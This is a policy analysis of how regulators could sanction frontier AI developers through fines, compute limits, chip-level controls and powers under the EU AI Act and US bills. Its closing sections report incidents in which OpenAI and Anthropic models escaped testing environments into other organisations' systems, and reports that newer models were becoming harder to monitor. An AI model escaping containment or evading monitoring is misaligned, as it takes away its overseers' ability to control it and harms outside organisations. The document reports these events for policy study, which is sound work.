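The most radical design makes the company pay in its own shares. John Coffee, an American law professor, proposed this "equity fine" in 1981 for companies that could not pay a large enough fine in cash. The company issues new shares to a public fund, which reduces everyone else's portion. To give the fund 1 percent, a company issues one new share for every 99 that exist. At a market value of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's fine would be

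0.01 × $1.75 trillion = $17.5 billion

or about 130 times the AI Act's maximum. The company would not lose any cash, so it would have no excuse to cut its safety staff or raise prices. Founders and employees with shares would feel the loss directly.

An equity fine makes the government a part-owner of the developer, which creates a conflict of interest when its supervisor decides whether to delay a model. To reduce this conflict, the fund could hold non-voting shares and sell them within a fixed time. The fine would still leave Zuckerberg in control of Meta, and it would be hard to value at a developer whose shares are not traded.

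### Which of these a court would uphold

European courts can annul a fine or change its amount. In the Android case, the lower court rejected one part of the Commission's findings and cut the fine by 5 percent, and the Court of Justice approved the lower court's reasoning. American courts apply the Constitution's ban on excessive fines, though the Supreme Court has not settled whether the ban protects companies. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a traveller because it found the forfeiture grossly disproportionate to his only offence, which was failing to report that he was taking the money abroad.

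Daily penalties are the most likely to work, because the company can end them by obeying. The European Commission imposed €899 million in daily penalties on Microsoft in 2008 because the company kept overcharging rivals for technical information after being ordered to stop. A court reduced this to €860 million in 2012. The order has to be clear for a daily penalty to work. Luxembourg's authority threatened Amazon with €746,000 a day, and a judge suspended the threat in December 2021 because the company could not tell precisely what it had to do. An order to finish four specified tests would probably be clear enough, but an order to improve safety culture would not.

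Disgorgement should also survive a legal challenge if the supervisor can prove the gain, since a company has little basis to object to losing money it was never entitled to. Ordering the company to pay a multiple of the gain is a punishment and would need stronger justification.

A ceiling based on training costs is probably safe if the supervisor can set fines well below it for lesser breaches. An automatic fine of $1 billion for filing a report late would invite the same objection as the traveller's $357,144. Equity fines would be the riskiest, mainly because they are so large. A court might accept a $17.5 billion fine for a developer that knowingly released a model that could help kill thousands of people, but almost certainly not for one that missed a deadline.

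Courts overturned Amazon's fine because the Luxembourg authority had not properly assessed negligence, and OpenAI's because the Italian authority had lost its jurisdiction. Neither fine was overturned for its size, so an AI supervisor that chose a modest fine could still lose in court for either reason.

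## Technical evidence on limits to compute and training runs

A rich developer can pay a fine and carry on as before, but it cannot do that under a compute limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That is about $109 million a day, so the AI Act's maximum fine of $135 million would equal about 30 hours of that spending. Developers would clearly feel a tight compute limit, but they would fear it only if a supervisor could measure their computing power and catch cheating.

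### How long a training run takes

Training a model consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which developers spread over many chips:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI measures data centres in "H100-equivalents", each with the peak performance of one H100, or roughly 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so a training run achieves only part of that peak. The part it achieves is called utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips takes

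10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Training the model takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips. A ceiling on the number of chips therefore delays a model without forbidding it. The developer could shorten the run to about 230 days by using better engineering to raise utilisation to 50 percent.

Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, to have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s when it is complete. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole site could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 38 hours. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it more than triples each year. A supervisor that set a limit as a fixed number of operations would therefore have to revise it often.

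### Forms of limit

| Limit | What someone has to measure | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one run | Operations used so far, including in smaller runs that feed into it | An auditor or cloud provider, using the developer's logs |
| Ceiling on total capacity | Chips the developer owns or rents, by type | The supervisor, using purchase records, leases and inspections |
| Ban on starting runs above a threshold | The planned size of each run, and whether the run follows the plan | The supervisor, using plans that the developer must file |
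| Required share for safety work | The purpose of every large computing job | An auditor who can read the developer's code and logs |
| Order to a cloud provider to cut supply | Which accounts belong to the developer and its affiliates | The cloud provider |

A ceiling on the compute used in a single training run stops the developer from training the largest models but doesn't limit how many smaller experiments it runs. A ban on starting large runs works like a deployment hold but applies before training, and the supervisor can lift it once the developer has fixed the fault. A ceiling on the developer's total compute capacity is the closest of the three to a bank's asset cap.

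Cloud companies could enforce several of these limits. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggested that regulators cap a customer's total use of computing power and have the cloud company apply the cap through its own software. A developer might have to submit audit results before getting the capacity for a large deployment. They did not want cloud companies to make the decisions, because those companies profit from selling more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) likewise proposed that cloud companies keep records, check what customers do and act against violations. Google sells computing power and also develops frontier models, so it would be policing its competitors and itself, a weakness that has become more obvious since these papers appeared.

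Requiring a modest share of compute for safety work would be a mild sanction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate, which covers one week. If a supervisor ordered Anthropic to raise that share to 20 percent, the compute left for other research would fall from 94 percent to 80 percent of the total, a cut of about 15 percent. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If its research compute grew as fast, the company would make up the loss in about six weeks.

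Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of computing power used to make models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and more goes to serving customers. At Anthropic's rate of growth, making up that loss would take about ten months. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety research, but it could discourage the safety research that developers find most useful.

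### What outsiders can see

Developers cannot hide the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2's computing hardware at about 946 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of San Diego. By November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it, at about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI has no legal powers and finds sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment or, when known, the number and type of chips.

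About 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. The method can reveal a very large undeclared data center, but it could not show that a developer had exceeded its ceiling by 10 percent.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI concentrates on those that will reach about 100 megawatts, but its own projections for Colossus 2 imply about 840 watts for each H100-equivalent:

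1,531 megawatts ÷ 1.824 million ≈ 840 watts

At 840 watts each, 100,000 H100-equivalents need only 84 megawatts. A site just under Epoch AI's threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

Satellite images also cannot show who is using the chips, or what for. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic arranged to use it from June 2026. A supervisor would need the rental contracts to enforce a ceiling on either company, and computer logs to know whether the chips were training a model, serving customers or idle.

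### Checking what the chips did

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways a developer can show that it has not carried out a forbidden run. It can show that its chips are incapable of one, for instance because the links between groups of chips are too slow. Or it can account for so many of its chip-hours that too few remain for the run. Auditors would keep a register of computing jobs and rerun parts of a selection of them, in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the declared work took place.

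No accounting will be perfect, and the tolerable error depends on the developer's size. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a developer determined to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and auditors cannot explain 6 percent of a month's chip-hours. The missing time is enough for a run of about 6 × 10^24 operations, well below 10^26. With two million chips, the same 6 percent is enough for

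0.06 × 2 million × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26

operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same point in general terms: a small fraction of all computing power could disappear into the margin of error. It also notes that small differences in computing power tend to produce small differences in performance. A developer that cheats by a few percent would therefore not gain much, unless the limit was meant to stop it from training large models at all.

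Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the developer would log every job with its user, chip type, time and data. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by purpose. About every two weeks, the developer would publish the totals and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real legal liability, partly so that chief executives and boards would check the figures themselves.

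Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* supports publishing how developers divide their computing power, and says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. In the first attempt at an outside check, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, planned to verify how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety work. METR could not finish because Anthropic changed the scope partway through, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. A supervisor with a legal right to the records would not need the company's agreement.

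### Limits built into the chips

Chips could in principle enforce a limit themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares several designs. One is a tamper-proof cap, which would halt a training run that was about to exceed its authorised number of operations. The cap would need new security hardware, and adding it would require a chip redesign or a difficult retrofit, which would take several years according to the paper. Another is offline licensing, where a chip stops working after a set number of operations unless an outside authority renews its licence. A software update could add this to existing chips within a year, but the paper rates that version low, presumably because an owner could tamper with the software.

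A limit on each chip also does little to stop a developer from splitting a large run into many small ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests having chips issue secure receipts for their work, which an auditor could add up across a company to check that no training run had exceeded the limit.

Slowing the links between groups of chips would make it impractical to combine them for one training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this restriction does not yet exist, and that nobody has published a calculation of what link speed would block frontier training but permit other large-scale computing. It rates cutting off a cloud customer as highly feasible, since cloud companies already suspend accounts. For the next few years, then, a supervisor would have to rely on cloud companies, logs and inspections. Chips that developers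 had already installed would remain outside any new hardware scheme for even longer.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States already regulates computing power as a service, though for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls, had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies rented the same chips in other countries. A rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this (BIS, 2026).

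A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

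12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre with the threshold number of chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Setting the threshold this low makes the rule harder to evade. To rent 100,000 H100s without a licence, a Chinese company would have to divide them among more than 130 data centres, and the rule counts sites that share work over a network as one. The rule also covers operators that buy chips for permitted customers and later reassign those chips to Chinese customers.

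Limits on compute work only if cloud companies know who their customers are. An American rule from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, already required such checks for some chip exports. It also required licence applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries.

It is too early to say how well companies will comply, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but the rule had an effect within days. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those four countries that Nvidia would not let their servers ship. Some bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for a Singapore cloud company that had planned to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. An executive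 at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The first weeks therefore show that a government can interrupt access to computing power very quickly, but not yet that it can do so precisely. SemiAnalysis also says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China, which suggests smugglers and middlemen evaded the older controls on a large scale.

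The rule would not help a supervisor limit an American developer in an American data centre. A legislature would have to create that power, but it could borrow the unit of measurement, the treatment of linked sites and the duty on suppliers, all of which now exist in law.

### Ways around a limit

A developer under a compute limit would look for ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and the whole industry is already getting better at this. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. These are mostly prices for running a model rather than training one,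 but better methods make training cheaper too. If the computing power needed to train a given capability fell threefold a year, then after two years a limit of 10^26 operations would allow a developer to train a capability that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today.

A developer can also improve a model after the main training run, either by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the successful attempts, or by letting it use more computing power on each answer. A limit that counted only the main run would miss both, so the limit has to cover later training too. The supervisor also has to decide when an improved model counts as a new one.

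Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's answers, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A restricted developer could try this with a competitor's model, although competitors have strong reasons to block it. Capabilities spread quickly in any case. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

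Spreading a run over many small sites is a weaker threat so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, over ordinary internet connections on several continents. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. With a trillion tokens, such a model needs

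6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations

or less than a thousandth of 10^26. The methods are improving rapidly, however, and a large developer could connect its sites with much faster links.

A developer might also move its computing abroad, beyond the reach of an order to a domestic cloud company. Finding enough capacity for a frontier developer would be difficult, at least in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The US government can also use its power over chip exports to reach a developer in other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the November rule, the government may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. A smaller country would be far less able to stop its developers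 from leaving.

These weaknesses matter most if the purpose is to prevent a dangerous capability from ever existing. A supervisor that wants to put pressure on one developer's managers can tolerate a good deal of leakage. Competitors also benefit from cheaper training and better methods, so a developer with half its usual computing power still falls behind them.

### AI research inside the developer

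Of a developer's internal uses of AI, a deployment hold is most likely to miss AI research, in which the developer's best model helps to build the next one. The evidence that this matters has become much stronger. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

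METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate. The company told investors in early November that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra (2026) thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had.

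How much a compute limit would slow this research depends on what is driving it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that the company probably also expanded the computing power it uses for experiments, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a simple model of progress in AI software:

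progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If a supervisor halves a developer's research compute, progress falls to

0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73

of its former rate, a cut of 27 percent. To make up for the loss, the developer would need about 76 percent more labour. AI might supply that before long, but AI workers also run on chips. By Anthropic's estimate, research led by AI took about 12 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, so a ceiling on all research compute would restrain the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

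The same model suggests that a deployment hold could speed up internal research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a developer without limits, serving customers takes 19 percent of computing power and capabilities research takes 64 percent. If a hold covered all of the developer's products and the idle chips went to research, research compute would rise by about 30 percent and progress by about 12 percent. Most holds would cover only one model, and a developer without sales would eventually struggle to pay for its chips. But a supervisor that imposed a long hold would be wise to limit research compute also.

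Developers can also hold back particular abilities. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had trained its newest models so that some skills useful for AI research, such as improving language model design, stayed at roughly the level of an earlier model. A supervisor could order something similar, though 杨 points out that the announcement alone does not show whether the restriction works.

### Adjusting and reversing a compute limit

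A supervisor can adjust a compute limit at least as finely as APRA adjusts a capital add-on. Under Tadepalli's formula, a 10 percent cut in research compute slows progress by less than 5 percent. Over six months, a developer would lose about eight days of progress from that cut and about seven weeks from a 50 percent cut. The real figures could be very different, since nobody has tested the formula on a developer under a limit, but the supervisor could start with a small cut and observe its effect.

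A limit on research compute is also like a capital add-on in that it spares customers, because the chips that serve them keep running. A supervisor can therefore threaten it more credibly than a long deployment hold. A ceiling on total capacity lacks this advantage, because the developer may choose to cut service to customers before it cuts research.

A compute limit is harder to reverse than a capital add-on, because a bank still has the money when APRA releases the add-on. A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy once the supervisor lifts the limit, but it does not get back the lost weeks, and a cloud company may have rented the chips to someone else by then. If AI research is speeding itself up, a developer that falls seven weeks behind may keep falling further behind after the limit is lifted. A wrongly imposed A$50 million add-on costs a bank about A$4 million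 a year, while a mistaken order to halve research compute could make a developer lose its place at the frontier.

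## The powers in AI laws and bills, and their first use

A supervisor can impose a sanction, such as halving a developer's research compute, only if a law allows it. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and members of the US Congress proposed several more in 2026. The EU's AI Act contains by far the strongest powers. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against model developers through its AI Office, has used only the mildest of these powers to date.

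### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act sets basic duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models on sale before August 2025, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

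The Commission would normally start by requesting information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it request the documents a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. It can hire independent experts and ask for access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts.

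The more serious sanctions are in *Article 93*, under which the Commission may request that a developer:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- carry out measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

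The first item leaves out Article 55, so the Commission apparently has to complete an evaluation before it can order a developer to contain its models better during testing. It can order a withdrawal without one, as long as the withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". The text therefore requires more groundwork for a moderate order than for the most drastic one, although a court would surely want strong evidence that a withdrawal was necessary.

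A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This resembles the enforceable undertaking that Commonwealth Bank gave APRA. The Commission might use such commitments to get changes in how a developer is run that it could not easily order. But the developer has to make the offer, and Commonwealth Bank had an A$1 billion capital add-on as an incentive to do so.

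*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds are breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the developer's side first. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

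The list of offences does not include broken commitments, so the Commission would have to argue that a developer who broke one had also infringed the Act or ignored a requested measure.

Article 101 also weakens the power to recall a model, because a fine is the only penalty it provides for refusing. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day, and a fifth of that comes from Europe. Anthropic's maximum fine, based on its 2025 revenue, would equal

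$135 million ÷ $4 million a day ≈ 34 days

of European sales. Open defiance is still unlikely. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again, and business customers would be nervous about a model that the authorities wanted off the market.

A daily penalty would solve much of this problem, and such penalties worked well against Apple and Microsoft. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in the sentence on how to set amounts, but it does not grant a power to impose one or give a rate. The Commission might struggle to defend a daily penalty on that basis.

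The Commission also has less access to people than to documents. The AI Act gives it no direct power to interview staff, take statements or inspect offices, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted. It has these powers under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Wills describes supervision as depending on regular contact with employees at all levels, and a developer's lawyers can prepare a written answer far more carefully than an engineer can prepare for a conversation.

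An exception applies when the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on sale. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described amendments that the EU was then negotiating. They would put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. These systems include ChatGPT and Claude, so the exception could become important.

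### Risk culture in the EU's code of practice

APRA can impose a capital add-on on a bank for poor risk culture. The nearest European equivalent is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but Meta has refused to sign.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the relevant commitment as requiring developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Developers must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which those people take a reasoned and balanced approach to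 risk.

The duty to assign responsibilities resembles British banks' duty to file statements of their senior managers' responsibilities, except that these developers do not need anyone's approval to appoint an executive. The duty to provide computing power comes closer than any other European rule to requiring a set share of compute for safety work, though it sets no percentage.

Enforcing the code would be harder than writing it. The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, but the code only helps to show what the Act requires. If a developer ignored its safety staff while its models kept passing their tests, the Commission, unlike APRA, would have to prove that this poor management amounted to a failure to assess or reduce systemic risk.

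Signing the code has some advantages. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Christoph adds that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Whether that worries Meta will depend on how burdensome the requests are.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A deployment hold can easily fail to cover those risks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

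The state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. But the state cannot reject a weak framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to promise little.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

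The amended act also creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish a yearly report, while the attorney general will handle lawsuits. Few American agencies have more experience continuously supervising individual firms. But the department's power over a bank comes largely from its ability to withhold or revoke the bank's licence, and the act does not require AI developers to have a licence.

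South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's science ministry more direct powers. Officials can inspect a company's offices and records, and the ministry can order the company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
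|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Any information needed to judge compliance | Set reports to the state | Set reports to the state | Records and office inspections |
| Official testing of a model | Yes, including source code | No | No | No specific power |
| Hold or withdrawal | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No | No | Order to stop a violation |
| Rules on governance | Duties in a voluntary code | Developer must follow its own framework | Developer must follow its own framework | Risk-management system for the largest models |
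| Removal of executives | No | No | No | No |
| Compute limit | No | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won |
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |

For the developer whose untested model earns $20 million a day, California's maximum penalty equals 72 minutes of revenue and South Korea's equals about a minute and a half. The fines could embarrass a large developer but not otherwise hurt it. These laws are more likely to be useful for providing information that could support a lawsuit or a tougher law later.

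### Proposals in the US Congress

American federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would set up a federal overseer in the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents. The largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to continuously assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards.

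The bill would license these verifiers rather than the developers. A verifier that wanted to keep its licence would have a reason to be strict, but it would also depend on a developer for its fees. Promontory's position at ANZ is similar. The verifier would need protection against the developer replacing it over a critical report.

Another House bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or otherwise limit a model in certain situations, including a loss of control. Developers would have to build in a kill switch, and would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking one and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

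The larger penalty would exceed Anthropic's maximum EU fine within a week. But a developer that disobeyed would still break even on the model that earns $20 million a day, so the ceiling is already too low for a very successful product. The bill also does little about ordinary bad management, because the department can act only in an emergency and cannot make a developer repair its safety procedures before one happens.

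*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would let the government act earlier, by blocking the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

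A power to block a release would be more credible than a power to withdraw a popular model. It would also give a developer that has evidence a reason to produce it quickly. But in September the negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws, so gaining a federal power to hold releases could mean losing California's and New York's rules.

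None of the three proposals has become law. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so the senators leading the talks will also change roles. John Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Ted Cruz will no longer chair the committee that would handle the bill. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts to test their models.

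The US government has already interrupted the use of frontier models without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The government was thus able to use export law to halt deployment quickly and reversibly, but doing so also cut off millions of people it did not mean to affect.

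### Executives and computing power

None of the four enacted laws lets an authority remove an executive of an AI developer. The fines also fall on companies, so a chief executive who approved a misleading answer to the Commission would probably lose nothing personally unless the board acted. The American proposals concentrate on disclosure, audits, blocked releases and shutdowns.

The EU left these powers out of the AI Act although its banking law already had them. That law lets the European Central Bank demand extra capital, restrict a bank's business, limit bonuses and remove members of the management who do not meet the legal requirements. The AI Act instead treats a model as a product, and product safety law is mostly about getting unsafe products off the market.

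The laws use computing power only to define which models or developers they cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while California, New York and South Korea use 10^26. Exceeding a threshold brings extra duties but doesn't require permission.

The Commission could try to impose a compute limit as a "mitigation measure" under Article 93, because the Act does not define that term narrowly. It would first have to evaluate a model and find serious grounds for concern. It might then ask the developer to fix a fault before starting a larger training run. A court might accept a short delay tied to a specific danger, but probably not a general ceiling on a developer's computing power, which would affect many models that the Commission had never examined.

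### From dialogue to formal requests

The Commission started at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, by holding technical discussions with developers. A note on its website, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these discussions "a first tool of choice". The Commission had held them since 2025 and said they would continue after August 2026, with the formal powers in reserve.

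The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

News reports differed about who received the Commission's safety questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received them, while the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen explained that the Commission was already in close contact with others. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports the Commission's statement on 1 September that it had written to more than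 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, which could give the impression that it had questioned all of them about safety.

The safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, how developers used outside safety advice, and monitoring after release. A company that does not reply risks a second request and then a fine. Mätzler reports that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may partly make up for the office's inability to interview employees.

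### The testing incidents

By then the Commission had a more urgent concern. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had got out of a testing environment and into other organisations' systems. One of OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's had entered the systems of three organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September.

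On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on the same day. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

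In October this was legally still a set of questions, although Euronews called it an investigation in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) said the cases could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

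If the cases open in January 2027 and take as long as recent ones under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, decisions would come between early 2028 and spring 2029. The models involved would be obsolete by then, but the maximum fine would be higher because both companies' turnover is growing fast.

The timing of the incidents may help the companies, because the July disclosures came before the Commission could impose fines. The duties already applied, but a lawyer could argue that the Commission should not punish conduct from before the penalty took effect. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor safeguards had continued after 2 August.

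The Commission would also have to prove at least negligence, and Luxembourg's authority lost its fine against Amazon on that point. An escape is some evidence of weak containment, but the Commission would need to know what precautions the developer took and what warnings it had. The questions the Commission has asked about risk assessments and security are a sensible start.

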